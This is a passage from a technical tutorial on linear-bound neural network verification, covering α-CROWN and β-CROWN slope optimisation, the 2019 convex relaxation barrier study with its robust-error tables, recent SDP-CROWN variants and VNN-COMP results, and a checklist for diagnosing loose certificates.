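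Fast-Lin and Neurify handle only ReLU, while CROWN also covers tanh, sigmoid and arctan and can use quadratic bounds as well as linear ones. The algorithm needs only an upper and a lower line for each operation, so its use has spread beyond activations. The tutorial on α,β-CROWN lists multiplication, division and trigonometric functions among the supported operations. Functions other than ReLU can also have a lower line with a free slope. For the absolute value, Shmuel and Katz use αz with any α between -1 and 1.

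### The best slopes reach the LP optimum

In query B, the best slopes give exactly the optimum of the triangle LP. This is true in general if the intervals are fixed and the triangles of the earlier layers already keep each z within its interval. The proof exchanges a minimum and a maximum, one layer at a time.

Let f_k(c) be the minimum of c·a over all output vectors a that the relaxation allows in layer k. Let x be an output vector that the relaxation allows in layer k - 1, or an input if k = 1, and let z = W·x + b.

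For a given x, each output a_j can take any value between the lower and upper edges of its triangle, independently of the others. So c·a is smallest when a_j equals max(0, z_j) wherever c_j is positive and lies on the upper edge wherever c_j is negative. Minimising that value over x gives f_k(c).

The number max(0, z_j) is also the largest value of α_j·z_j for slopes between 0 and 1. The best slope is 1 if z_j is positive and 0 if it is negative. We can therefore write f_k(c) as

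the minimum over x of the maximum over α of (a function that is linear in x for fixed α, and linear in α for fixed x).

Both x and α range over closed, bounded, convex sets, so the minimax theorem lets us swap the minimum and maximum without changing the value. The slopes are then chosen first, and the inner problem is to minimise one linear expression over the outputs of layer k - 1. This is the same expression the backward pass has after substituting the lines for layer k. Its minimum is f_(k-1) at the new coefficients, plus a constant.

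The same argument applies to layer k - 1 and each earlier layer down to the input, where the closed formula gives the exact minimum over the box. So f_k(c) is the largest bound that a backward pass can reach with any choice of slopes. For one margin, one slope per unstable neuron is enough to reach it.

Before the exchange, each neuron's slope can depend on the input, so it would be 0 or 1. After the exchange, the same slope has to work for all inputs, and the best compromise may be a fraction, such as the 1/2 in query B.

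Chiu and colleagues write α-CROWN as this recursion, with a maximum over α in each layer. They also prove that, for a single layer whose pre-activations can take any values in a box of intervals, the best linear lower bound reaches the exact minimum of c·ReLU(z). They conclude that all of α-CROWN's looseness comes from enclosing the true set of pre-activations in a box, and none from its choice of lines.

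### When the intervals contain extra information

The condition on the intervals is necessary. For example, an integer program gives the interval [-1, 1] for z4, which the first-layer triangles don't imply. With that interval, the triangle LP for query C returns 1.1. A backward pass uses the interval only to draw the upper edge, a4 ≤ (z4 + 1)/2. It then substitutes the first-layer edges and gets 2.1 - (x1 + 2)/2, which gives a lower bound of 0.6 for any choice of lower slopes.

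An extra multiplier β closes the gap between the backward pass and the LP. If z4 ≤ 1, then β(z4 - 1) is zero or negative for any β ≥ 0, so adding it to the expression keeps the bound valid. With β = 1/2, the expression becomes 2.1 - (z4 + 1)/2 + (z4 - 1)/2 = 1.1, which matches the LP.

The same problem occurs whenever a verifier splits a neuron into its two cases. Splitting adds a constraint such as z1 ≥ 0, which limits the inputs, but a plain backward pass only fixes the neuron as active and still minimises over the whole box. In query B, with both neurons split, the margin in the case where both are active is x1 + 0.2. The true minimum in that case is 0.2, but the pass includes x1 = -1 and returns -0.8. It returns -0.8 in the other three cases too, so a verifier that uses only plain passes cannot prove query B even after splitting every neuron.

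Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound with such passes is incomplete for this reason. Their verifier calls an LP solver when the passes stop improving the bounds or when no unstable neurons remain to split.

*Beta-CROWN* removes most of the need for a solver. It gives each split constraint a multiplier β and adds the resulting term to the expression when the backward pass reaches the split neuron. When both neurons are active, subtracting z1/2 + z2/2 from x1 + 0.2 leaves 0.2, the exact minimum. With these multipliers, the pass solves a problem equivalent to the linear program with split constraints. The paper reports that optimising β also rules out many combinations of splits that no input satisfies.

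### Gradient ascent in practice

The minimax argument proves that good slopes exist but does not give their values. α-CROWN searches for them by gradient ascent. It runs a backward pass, computes how the bound changes with each slope, moves the slopes to raise the bound, and resets any slope that has left [0, 1] to the nearest end. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes an implementation that starts from CROWN's slopes, and notes that the effect of poor slopes in one layer compounds through later layers.

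On query B with slopes of (0, 0), the pass's expression is 0.2 - x1, which has its minimum at x1 = 1. At the point (1, 0), z1 and z2 are both 1, so raising either slope raises the expression there. A step of 0.1 in each slope improves the bound from -0.8 to -0.6, and five such steps reach the optimum, 0.2. With a step of 0.3, however, the slopes go from 0 to 0.3 to 0.6 and then back to 0.3, and the bound alternates between -0.2 and 0 without ever becoming positive. An implementation therefore needs to reduce its step size as it goes, and it can also keep the best bound found so far.

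In a network with one hidden layer, the bound is a minimum of functions that are linear in the slopes, so it is concave and gradient ascent can't get stuck at a local peak. In deeper networks, the slopes of different layers multiply each other and this guarantee no longer holds. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not find the best slopes, so with fixed intervals its bound can be worse than the LP's.

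The running time is proportional to the number of steps. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* notes that T steps take T full backward passes, and that DeepPoly is the case with no steps and slopes of 0 or 1. Even so, Xu and colleagues estimate that optimised passes on a GPU are 10 to 100 times faster than solving a linear program.

They tested this inside branch and bound on three CIFAR-10 networks, with the same one-hour limit per property that Bunel and colleagues used. The three verifiers below use the same kind of rule to choose which neuron to split. The first bounds each subproblem with an LP solver, the second with the Lagrangian decomposition of Bunel and colleagues, and the third with α-CROWN. Each entry gives the average time and share of properties that timed out.

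| Test set | LP solver | Lagrangian decomposition | α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base network, easy | 522.5 s, 0% | 15.7 s, 0% | 11.9 s, 0% |
| Base network, medium | 1,335.4 s, 0% | 51.9 s, 0.4% | 42.0 s, 0% |
| Base network, hard | 2,875.2 s, 35.2% | 628.0 s, 13.4% | 633.9 s, 13.0% |
| Wide network | 3,325.7 s, 50.3% | 510.6 s, 11.4% | 375.2 s, 8.5% |
| Deep network | 2,855.2 s, 54.0% | 230.1 s, 4.4% | 81.6 s, 1.6% |

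The gain over the LP solver is large on every test set, and somewhat understated on the last three, where the one-hour limit cut off many of the solver's runs. The gain over Lagrangian decomposition is smaller, and the two methods are about equally fast on the hard properties of the base network. α-CROWN's advantage is clearest on the deep network, where it needed 1,439 subproblems on average and the decomposition needed 6,721. This is probably because α-CROWN can tighten the hidden intervals together with the output bound, which should matter more in a deeper network.

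The table measures whole verifiers, so it doesn't isolate the tightness of a single bound. On the easy properties, the LP solver needed 585 subproblems and α-CROWN needed 2,589. The extra subproblems didn't matter much because α-CROWN processed 400 at a time on this network.

*Beta-CROWN* improved on these results by adding the split multipliers. It reports a speedup of up to 1,000 times over branch and bound with LP solvers on a CIFAR-10 benchmark. When stopped early and used as an incomplete verifier, the method verified more images than a verifier based on semidefinite programming, in about a thousandth of the time. Semidefinite relaxations are usually tighter but take much more computation.

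Chiu and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that backward passes scale to networks with millions of neurons, while semidefinite relaxations remain impractical above about 10,000. Their method keeps the backward recursion and its optimised slopes but replaces the box of intervals with a closer fit to the true set of pre-activations. For inputs in a Euclidean ball, where a box fits especially badly, it raised the share of verified images on five networks by 17% to 57.5% over the best earlier methods.

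## Measuring how far the optimal bound falls short

LP-ALL gives the best bound of any method that encloses each ReLU separately, so no such method can get closer to the exact minimum. On the example network, its bound is 1 below the exact minimum on queries A and C and equal to it on query B. The bound on C is still positive, so only A remains unproved.

Salman and colleagues made the same kind of comparison on trained image classifiers in 2019. They concluded that LP-ALL's bound mostly isn't tight enough to matter in practice, and they called this limit a convex relaxation barrier. Their tables support this conclusion for only two of their three training methods.

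### What the 2019 study compared

The study compared LP-ALL with LP-LAST, which uses a solver only for the final program, and LP-GREEDY, which uses Wong and Kolter's one-pass dual bound and no solver. To find the true answer, it ran PGD and the integer-programming (MILP) verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, with a limit of 3,600 seconds.

The networks differed mainly in how they were trained:

- NOR networks went through ordinary training.
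- ADV networks trained on images that PGD had altered.
- LPD networks trained on the Wong–Kolter dual bound itself, so gradient descent pushed their weights towards values for which that bound is good.

Solving the study's roughly 100 million programs took more than 22 CPU-years, or about seven seconds each, on cluster nodes with two virtual processors and 7 GB of memory. Salman and colleagues built their own scheduler because the programs were so short that any delay in handing them out would have added a lot to the total time.

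A network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons needs up to 409 linear programs per image (two per hidden neuron and one for each of the nine margins), or about four million for a test set of 10,000 images. Salman and colleagues therefore used whole test sets only for very small networks, and ten images for each larger network.

### Robust error on handwritten digits

The robust error of a classifier is the share of test inputs that it misclassifies or that an allowed perturbation can make it misclassify. An attack gives a lower bound on this share, because every violation it finds is real. A verifier gives an upper bound, because any image without a proof might be vulnerable. The MILP solver gives both bounds, which differ by the share of images on which it ran out of time.

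The first experiment used MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. MLP-A has one hidden layer of 500 neurons, and MLP-B has two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and ε is the largest change allowed to each pixel. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of the gap between LP-GREEDY and the exact answer that LP-ALL closes. Where the exact answer is unknown, the share is given as a range.

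| Network | ε | PGD | MILP | LP-ALL | LP-GREEDY | Gap closed by LP-ALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-MLP-B | 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% | 36–44% |
| ADV-MLP-B | 0.05 | 6.06% | 6.11–11.38% | 23.29% | 33.09% | 36–45% |
| ADV-MLP-B | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% | 18–26% |
| ADV-MLP-A | 0.1 | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | 60.14% | 67.50% | 14–20% |
| NOR-MLP-B | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% | 35–40% |
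| NOR-MLP-B | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% | 18–37% |
| NOR-MLP-B | 0.05 | 53.37% | 53.37–94.04% | 97.95% | 99.39% | 3–27% |
| LPD-MLP-B | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% | 28% |
| LPD-MLP-B | 0.2 | 33.85% | 36.33% | 37.50% | 41.67% | 78% |
| LPD-MLP-B | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% | 95% |
| LPD-MLP-B | 0.4 | 81.85% | 83.17% | 83.62% | 87.89% | 90% |

The first seven rows support the conclusion that a barrier exists. For ADV-MLP-B at ε = 0.1, the MILP solver proved 65.63% of the images robust, and LP-ALL proved 38.41%. So at least 27% of the images are robust but LP-ALL cannot prove it. LP-ALL proves 46% of the robust images if all the images the MILP solver left undecided are robust, and 59% if they are all vulnerable.

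ADV-MLP-A has only one hidden layer, so interval arithmetic gives exact intervals and every method uses the same triangles. The improvement from 67.50% to 60.14% therefore comes entirely from solving the final program. The remaining gap of 29 percentage points to the MILP solver's upper bound exists even with exact intervals.

The time limit makes some rows much less informative than others. On the NOR network at ε = 0.05, the MILP solver left 41% of the images undecided, so LP-ALL's upper bound of 97.95% could be anywhere from 4 to 45 points too high. The bounds look close to the MILP solver's upper bound in this row only because the solver left so many images undecided. At ε = 0.02 it left only 3% undecided, so LP-ALL's upper bound is known to be between 13 and 16 points above the true robust error.

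### Networks trained on the bound

On the LPD networks, the MILP solver finished every image within the time limit, so the true robust error is known. These rows give the cleanest measurement in the study, and they differ greatly from the others. The next table converts them into numbers of images.

| ε | Robust images (of 10,000) | Proved by LP-ALL | Proved by LP-GREEDY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8,555 | 8,276 (96.7%) | 8,168 (95.5%) |
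| 0.2 | 6,367 | 6,250 (98.2%) | 5,833 (91.6%) |
| 0.3 | 4,015 | 3,983 (99.2%) | 3,315 (82.6%) |
| 0.4 | 1,683 | 1,638 (97.3%) | 1,211 (72.0%) |

At ε = 0.3, LP-ALL fails to certify 32 of the 4,015 robust images, and LP-GREEDY fails to certify 700, so the summary that the exact solution doesn't significantly improve on faster methods is wrong for this network. The study's claim that the optimal relaxation cannot give tight bounds in any of its cases also seems too strong, since LP-ALL's upper bound of 60.17% on the robust error is close to the exact value of 59.85%.

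Salman and colleagues call the improvement at large ε much more significant in relative terms, but point out that it amounts to only 4 to 7 percentage points and that the networks involved are poor classifiers, which few people would want to certify. The network trained for ε = 0.3 misclassifies 39% of unaltered digits, and the one for ε = 0.4 misclassifies 68%. At ε = 0.1, where the network misclassifies only 4% of unaltered digits, LP-GREEDY already certifies nearly all the robust images and LP-ALL adds little. This is a fair argument about usefulness, but the barrier is a claim about tightness, and the LPD rows contradict that claim. The triangle is the same in all eleven rows, so the size of the gap depends strongly on the weights.

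The same rows also show how many violations PGD misses. PGD found an adversarial example for 88% to 91% of the correctly classified images that have one. At ε = 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, LP-ALL's upper bound was closer to the true value than PGD's lower bound. At ε = 0.3, the two bounds were 2.88 points apart, and PGD's misses accounted for 2.56 of them. Someone who saw only the two bounds would probably attribute the gap to the relaxation, although most of it comes from the attack. At ε = 0.1, PGD was closer, at 1.06 points below the true value, while LP-ALL was 2.79 points above it.

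### How large a perturbation each method can certify

The second experiment bounded the minimum adversarial distortion, which is the radius of the largest box around an image that contains no adversarial example. Each relaxation method gives a lower bound, the largest ε at which it can still prove that the box contains none. PGD gives an upper bound, the smallest ε at which it finds an adversarial example. Salman and colleagues found these values by repeatedly raising and lowering ε.

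In Query A of the example network, suppose x1 and x2 lie in [-ε, ε] instead of [-1, 1]. The true maximum of a1 + a2 is 2ε, so the margin 2.5 - a1 - a2 stays positive for every ε below 1.25. The pre-activations lie in [-2ε, 2ε], so the upper edges of the two triangles give a1 + a2 ≤ x1 + 2ε ≤ 3ε, and the triangle LP proves the property only for ε below 0.83. The true radius is therefore 1.5 times the one the LP certifies. Interval arithmetic gives the looser bound a1 + a2 ≤ 4ε, which proves the property only for ε below 0.625, half the true radius.

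The study reports a percentage gap g, which is the PGD radius minus the certified radius, divided by the PGD radius. For query A, g is one third for the triangle LP. The PGD radius is 1/(1 - g) times the certified radius, so it is twice as large at a gap of 50% and five times as large at 80%.

The table gives the median gaps over ten images as factors. In each cell, the first number is for LP-GREEDY and the second for LP-ALL. The "small" and "wide" networks have two convolutional layers, and a higher number after "wide" means more filters. The "deep" networks have two or four convolutional layers. The last three MNIST networks are fully connected.

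| Data and network | NOR | ADV | LPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | 3.24 → 2.59 | 2.11 → 1.80 | 1.42 → 1.36 |
| MNIST, wide-1 | 2.43 → 2.11 | 1.77 → 1.60 | 1.51 → 1.44 |
| MNIST, wide-2 | 3.16 → 2.53 | 1.99 → 1.72 | 1.48 → 1.27 |
| MNIST, wide-4 | 3.60 → 2.71 | 2.68 → 2.23 | 1.54 → 1.42 |
| MNIST, wide-8 | 4.08 → 3.26 | 2.81 → 2.25 | missing |
| MNIST, deep-1 | 2.99 → 2.24 | 1.66 → 1.56 | 1.28 → 1.22 |
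| MNIST, deep-2 | 6.44 → 4.68 | 1.65 → 1.57 | missing |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 500 | 3.93 → 2.71 | 6.49 → 4.77 | missing |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 100 | 2.79 → 2.33 | 4.02 → 2.77 | 1.42 → 1.36 |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 100 | 2.11 → 1.84 | 1.57 → 1.49 | 1.33 → 1.27 |
| CIFAR-10, small | 1.98 → 1.79 | 1.53 → 1.33 | 2.12 → 1.76 |
| CIFAR-10, wide-1 | 1.75 → 1.65 | 1.99 → 1.73 | 1.70 → 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10, wide-2 | 2.42 → 2.10 | 1.54 → 1.34 | 1.91 → 1.66 |
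| CIFAR-10, wide-4 | 1.67 → 1.49 | 2.02 → 1.76 | 1.82 → 1.66 |

For the NOR and ADV networks on MNIST, Salman and colleagues summarise the factor as 1.5 to 5. LP-ALL fits this range almost exactly, with factors from 1.49 to 4.77, but LP-GREEDY (6.44 and 6.49) and LP-LAST both exceed 5 on the same two networks. For the LPD networks, Salman and colleagues give a factor below 1.5, which LP-GREEDY slightly exceeds twice.

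The study's summary for CIFAR-10, a factor of 1.5 to 2 across all models, fits the results less well. LP-ALL's factors run from 1.33 to 2.10, and five of the twelve networks are outside the stated range, two of them by 0.02 or less. The study also tested ten untrained networks with random weights and summarised their factors as 2 to 3. LP-ALL's factors on these networks run from 1.71 to 4.07, and seven of the ten are outside the stated range.

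The result still holds because every factor is well above 1, but the ranges make the results look more uniform than they are. On CIFAR-10, for example, training on the dual bound didn't reliably produce a smaller gap than PGD training. On the small network, the factor is 1.76 for LPD and 1.33 for ADV. One possible reason is that the search went far beyond the radius used in training. The small LPD network was trained at ε = 8/255, about 0.031, and LP-ALL certified an average radius of 0.078 for it.

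LP-ALL raised the average certified radius over LP-GREEDY by 5% to 43% on MNIST and by 8% to 22% on CIFAR-10. In the deepest networks, most of the gain came from better intervals. On the ADV network with nine layers of 500 neurons, solving only the final program raised the radius by 6%, while solving for the intervals too raised it by 37%. That network still had the worst LP-ALL factor in the table. Its average certified radius was 0.0285, less than a third of the 0.1 radius used in its training.

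### How much weight the distortion numbers can bear

With only ten images per network, the result can depend on the averaging method. On the ADV network with two layers of 100 neurons, the median gap gives a factor of 1.49, while dividing the average PGD radius by the average certified radius gives 1.86 for the same images. A few images with large radii can cause such a difference. Both numbers are reasonable summaries, and the paper's range uses the lower one. The paper's plots show 95% confidence intervals, but its tables do not.

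The search for LP-LAST and LP-ALL stopped when a step was smaller than 5% of the LP-GREEDY radius, because each step required solving many programs. In four MNIST rows, the reported radius for both is exactly 1.05 times the LP-GREEDY radius, which suggests that the search took one step up and stopped. The true improvement in those rows could be several percentage points higher or lower than 5%. Three of the four rows are for LPD networks, so these numbers can't show whether LP-ALL is better than LP-LAST on those networks.

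The tolerance can reverse the order of the methods. LP-LAST uses the same intervals as LP-GREEDY and solves the final program at least as well, so without the tolerance its radius couldn't be smaller. But on one random CIFAR-10 network, the study reports a radius of 0.00852 for LP-LAST and 0.00893 for LP-GREEDY, a difference of just under 5%.

PGD is the more serious problem because this experiment treats its result as the true one. If PGD misses an adversarial example at some radius, the search moves on to a larger radius, and the measured gap grows even though the relaxation is no looser. On query A, a PGD run that starts where both neurons are inactive would find no violation at any radius, and the measured gap would approach 100%. PGD rarely fails this badly on real networks, but in the robust-error experiment it missed about a tenth of the vulnerable images on the LPD networks. The factors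 in the table are therefore upper limits on the true factors. The many factors above 2 on NOR networks would be hard to explain by PGD's failures alone, since PGD and the MILP solver's lower bound nearly agree on the normally trained MLP-B. PGD's failures could much more easily explain a factor of 1.3.

The robust-error experiment has none of these three problems. It used whole test sets and had no search tolerance, and its MILP results don't rely on PGD. But it covers only networks with 200 or 500 hidden neurons, so the evidence about the size of the gap is stronger for these very small networks than for larger ones.

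### Exact answers since 2019

LP-ALL's numbers remain the limit for methods in its family, even when faster ones appear. α-CROWN, for example, can't certify a robust error below 61.59% on ADV-MLP-B at ε = 0.1, however many gradient steps it takes. Only a method outside that family, such as one that splits cases, can do better. The MILP results could change, though, because a current verifier could probably decide many of the 1,812 images that the MILP solver left open on that network.

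Exact bounds are still hard to compute with integer programming. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) reports that a MILP formulation generally doesn't give accurate bounds when there are hundreds of unstable neurons, even with a strong commercial solver such as Gurobi. Comparisons with exact bounds therefore tend to use small networks, as they did in 2019.

*(DNN)²*, a recent comparison of this kind, tests several relaxations against exact MILP answers on 100 ReLU networks. A standard semidefinite relaxation left significant gaps, but a stronger one that also constrains products of variables matched the exact answer in 95% of the instances. The paper describes an inherent barrier for linear relaxations, much as Salman and colleagues did seven years earlier, but its result suggests that convex relaxations in general need not be loose on small networks.

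*Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) also measures the value of solving a program for every neuron, in networks whose inputs are graphs. Its more precise method solves a linear program for every unstable ReLU, while a faster variant uses interval bounds for a chosen share of them. In one test with ε = 0.01, the full method verified nine graphs. The variant that used interval bounds for 90% of the unstable neurons verified six and ran 8.7 times faster. On another benchmark, every setting verified the same number of graphs, and the variants were two to nine times faster. These counts compare two relaxations, so they don't show how many of the remaining graphs are robust. They agree with the 2019 result that better intervals can matter a lot on one problem and not at all on another.

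The verification competition provides many more exact answers. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 main-track instances, 1,493 with proofs and 1,082 with counterexamples, and second-placed NeuralSAT solved 2,437. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* concludes that the best tools are converging on branch and bound with fast linear bounds computed on GPUs. Some of the competition's CIFAR-100 classifiers have 3.8 million parameters, and the tools had 100 seconds per image. In 2019, Salman and colleagues' MILP solver could not settle every image on networks with 200 hidden neurons, even with an hour per image. The networks, perturbations and hardware differ, but exact verification clearly now works at a much larger scale.

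Rounding has little effect on these counts. When the organisers also accepted counterexamples that violated the property only if allowed a tolerance of one millionth, the totals of the four leading tools changed by at most 18 instances.

However, these results don't show how large the triangle's gap is, because the benchmark designers select the instances. For the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet benchmarks, they removed the images that plain CROWN could already verify. For a benchmark of vision transformers, they also removed images on which PGD found a violation in 1,000 restarts. A single backward pass with CROWN's slopes therefore fails on all the remaining images, and the share that a better bound verifies there would underestimate its share on ordinary images. Another benchmark consists of existing problems whose networks were rewritten to make stable neurons unstable without changing the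 function each network computes. This makes the properties harder to prove.

The 2026 competition included a tool whose results roughly show what these bounds achieve without branching. SuperSimple, which Konstantin Kaulen built as a baseline, first runs PGD. If PGD finds no counterexample, it tries CROWN and then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if both fail. It never splits a neuron, so it can't prove anything that LP-ALL couldn't. Ladner and colleagues list it ninth out of 13, ahead of nnenum, which splits cases and can in principle decide any ReLU problem given enough time.

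SuperSimple's ninth place is weak evidence that a single bound often suffices. Part of its score comes from counterexamples that PGD found, and it entered every benchmark, while nnenum entered 12. The score on each benchmark is relative to the best tool, so the placing can't be converted into a share of instances proved. Kaulen's description explains the baseline's purpose better. He regards a benchmark as largely solved, and no longer useful for measuring progress, if the baseline solves almost every instance.

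The tools in the first four places (α,β-CROWN, vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT) all split cases when a bound fails, so a loose triangle need not leave a property unproved, but it does give them more subproblems to solve. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Bunel and colleagues, for example, the verifier that used Gurobi needed more than a thousand subproblems per property, where a tight enough triangle LP would have needed only one.

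Some researchers now try to reduce this work before verification starts. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) adds a penalty to the training objective for the LP relaxation gap at each training point, and measures the effect on the number of unstable neurons, the gap and the time that exact solvers need. In the LPD rows of the 2019 study, the triangle LP came within 0.32 percentage points of the exact robust error, which suggests that this approach can work.

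## Finding where the remaining error comes from

On query A, the triangle LP's bound is 1 below the exact minimum, even though the intervals are exact and the solver has found the LP's optimum. All of the error comes from the region over which the verifier draws the triangles.

### The diamond and the square

At the LP's optimum x = (1, 0), both pre-activations are 1, and the upper edges allow outputs of 1.5 instead of 1. Each edge joins (-2, 0) to (2, 2), so the point (1, 1.5) is a weighted average of these end points, with weight 3/4 on (2, 2) and 1/4 on (-2, 0). For one neuron alone, this average is valid because some inputs give z1 = 2 and others give z1 = -2.

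This does not hold for the two neurons together. The reachable pairs (z1, z2) fill only a diamond, because z1 + z2 = 2·x1 and z1 - z2 = 2·x2 both lie between -2 and 2. The diamond has half the area of the square given by the two intervals. If z1 = 2 and z2 = 2 each have weight 3/4, at least half of the total weight must fall on the pair (2, 2), a corner of the square that no input reaches. At that corner a1 + a2 = 4, while on the diamond the sum never exceeds 2.

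The LP's equations tie z1 and z2 to the inputs, so it minimises the margin only over reachable pairs, which form the diamond. The triangles' upper edges, however, depend only on the separate bounds on z1 and z2, which form the square.

| Upper bound on a1 + a2 must hold over | Margin minimised over | Lower bound on query A |
|---|---|---|
| Square | Square | -1.5 |
| Square | Diamond | -0.5 |
| Diamond | Diamond | 0.5 |

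The first row is the interval bound and the second is the triangle LP. In the third row, the best upper bound is a1 + a2 ≤ x1 + 1, which no pair of separate triangles can express.

### Three sources of looseness

Salman and colleagues name three places where a relaxation of this family can lose accuracy.

The loss just described comes from the box domain. The verifier bounds each activation over a box of intervals, so it discards the correlations between neurons in the same layer.

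Errors also compound over layers, because the verifier computes each interval from earlier relaxations. In query C, the true maximum of z4 is 1, but the first-layer triangles allow 2. The final program then takes a4 = 2, at the corner where the fourth triangle touches the ReLU, so the fourth neuron adds no error. The bound is still 0.1 instead of 1.1 because of the first layer's error. With the looser interval [-1, 3], the fourth triangle adds another 0.25. A triangle's largest error grows in proportion to its interval, so if each layer widened the intervals by 10%, ten layers would multiply the triangles' errors by about 2.6. Salman and colleagues note that this can also be a problem in recurrent networks, which apply the same layer many times.

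Finally, the relaxation loses a little precision at each unstable neuron. Splitting such a neuron into its two cases removes its triangle, but the bound may not improve until the verifier splits other neurons too. Suppose a verifier splits the first neuron in query A. In the inactive case, a1 = 0 and a2 is at most 2, so the LP gives 0.5, which proves this case. In the active case, the interval of z2 is still [-2, 2]. At the input (1, 1), the LP can then take a1 = 2 and a2 = 1, which gives -0.5 again. The verifier proves the property only after it also splits the second neuron.

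The total error is not the sum of these three losses. If the pre-activations in a network with one hidden layer could reach every point of their box, the separate triangles would give the exact minimum, however many neurons were unstable. An unstable neuron in such a network causes an error only because the box contains points that the pre-activations can't reach.

With more layers, some error remains even without boxes. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives an example on the same input square, with z1 = -x1 - 1.5·x2 - 0.5 and z2 = -x1 + 1.5·x2 - 0.5. The outputs (a1, a2) can be (2, 0) or (0, 2) but never their midpoint, (1, 1). Later layers compute abs(a1 - 1) + abs(a2 - 1), which is at least 1 for every reachable output, with a minimum of exactly 1, but is 0 at (1, 1). Every convex set that contains the reachable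 outputs also contains (1, 1), so a verifier that passes only such a set to the next layer can't prove a lower bound above 0. Scaling up the last layer's weights makes the error arbitrarily large.

### Geometric and functional loss

Chiu and colleagues divide the error between the two steps that a backward pass takes at each layer. The pass first encloses the reachable pre-activations in a simpler set, and the error from making this set too large is geometric loss. It then replaces the ReLUs with a linear function that is valid over the set, and the error from not using the best such function is functional loss. All of the error on query A is geometric. On query B, CROWN's result of -0.8 has functional loss, because better slopes raise it to 0.2. α-CROWN can remove the functional loss over a box by optimising its slopes, but it keeps the box, so any geometric loss remains.

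The distinction matters most for Euclidean perturbations, which limit the total distance an attacker can move the input. The smallest box around an n-dimensional ball has corners √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) proves that, for a ball centred at zero, linear bounds drawn over the box can be up to √n times looser than those drawn over the ball.

Suppose the inputs of the example network range over the disc of radius 1 instead of the square. Then z1² + z2² is at most 2, so the reachable pairs (z1, z2) form a disc of radius 1.41, and each pre-activation lies in [-1.41, 1.41]. The triangles give a1 + a2 ≤ x1 + 1.41, and the lower bound on query A is 0.09. A linear bound that has to hold only over the disc gives a1 + a2 ≤ x1 + 1, which raises the lower bound to 0.5, the exact minimum. The triangles' constant of 1.41 is √2 times too large, which is the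 worst possible factor for two neurons, and the worst factor for 100 neurons is 10.

*SDP-CROWN* does this inside an ordinary backward pass by intersecting the box with an ellipsoid whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes. But a weight matrix usually tilts and squashes the set it receives. For example, a layer with z1 = x1 + 0.1·x2 and z2 = x1 - 0.1·x2 turns the unit disc into a thin tilted ellipse, 1.41 from centre to tip and 0.14 from centre to side. *SDP-CROWN* would enclose this ellipse in a disc of radius 1.41, which is ten times too wide in the narrow direction. It also keeps α-CROWN's slope and adjusts only the constant, which causes functional loss when the ellipsoid isn't centred at zero.

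Chiu and colleagues' new method, affine-image SDP-CROWN, changes both steps. It describes the pre-activations by applying the layer's weights to the set enclosing the previous layer's outputs. For a Euclidean ball of inputs, this description is exact at the first layer, and at later layers its only error comes from earlier ones. The method also optimises the slope together with the constant. Exact optimisation would require a large semidefinite constraint at every step, so the method uses a stricter condition on the sums of entries in each matrix row, which a GPU can check quickly. For convolutional layers, most of those entries are zero.

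The table gives the percentage of images each method verified on five networks trained without limiting how fast their outputs can change. The PGD column gives the percentage of images on which the PGD attack failed, so no verifier can exceed it.

| Network | Radius | α-CROWN | β-CROWN, with splitting | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image, with splitting | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
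| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.15 | 3 | 29.5 | 42 | 69 | 86.5 | 98 |
| MNIST, PGD training | 0.25 | 0 | 2.5 | 33 | 90.5 | 96.5 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8/255 | 5 | 24 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 61.5 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 9 | 39.5 | 49 | 63.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4 | 32/255 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 14.5 | 37.5 | 42 | 53 |

On the second network, α-CROWN verified no images, although at least 96.5% of them are robust. Splitting for up to 150 seconds per image raised its share only to 2.5%. The new method took 4.4 seconds on average without splitting. These results are for radii at which α-CROWN fails almost completely, and the methods' bounds are much closer together at small radii. Chiu and colleagues also added their changes one at a time. Optimising the slope alone improved on *SDP-CROWN*, and adding the affine image improved the bound further, so both kinds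 of loss were present.

### Diagnosing a failed certificate

When a verifier returns a negative bound, a few checks, ordered roughly by the computation they need, can show which loss is responsible.

1. **Run an attack.** If PGD finds a negative margin, there is nothing to diagnose. Otherwise, the distance between PGD's smallest margin and the certified bound is the largest error that the relaxation can have made. Many restarts are worthwhile, because a weak attack makes a good relaxation look loose.
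2. **Count the unstable neurons in each layer.** With none, the network is linear on the region and the bound is exact. With a few dozen, splitting or an integer program will often settle the query, and further diagnosis is unnecessary. If the number rises sharply in later layers, loose intervals are a likely cause.
3. **Refine the intervals.** Recompute them with backward passes or linear programs, starting with the neurons that have large triangles and large coefficients in the margin, and then recompute the bound. A clear improvement means that errors were compounding. Skip the first layer if the input region is a box, because its intervals are already exact.
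4. **Optimise the slopes with the intervals held fixed.** Any improvement at this step is functional loss. α-CROWN normally changes the slopes and the intervals together, which gives better bounds but hides which of the two was at fault.
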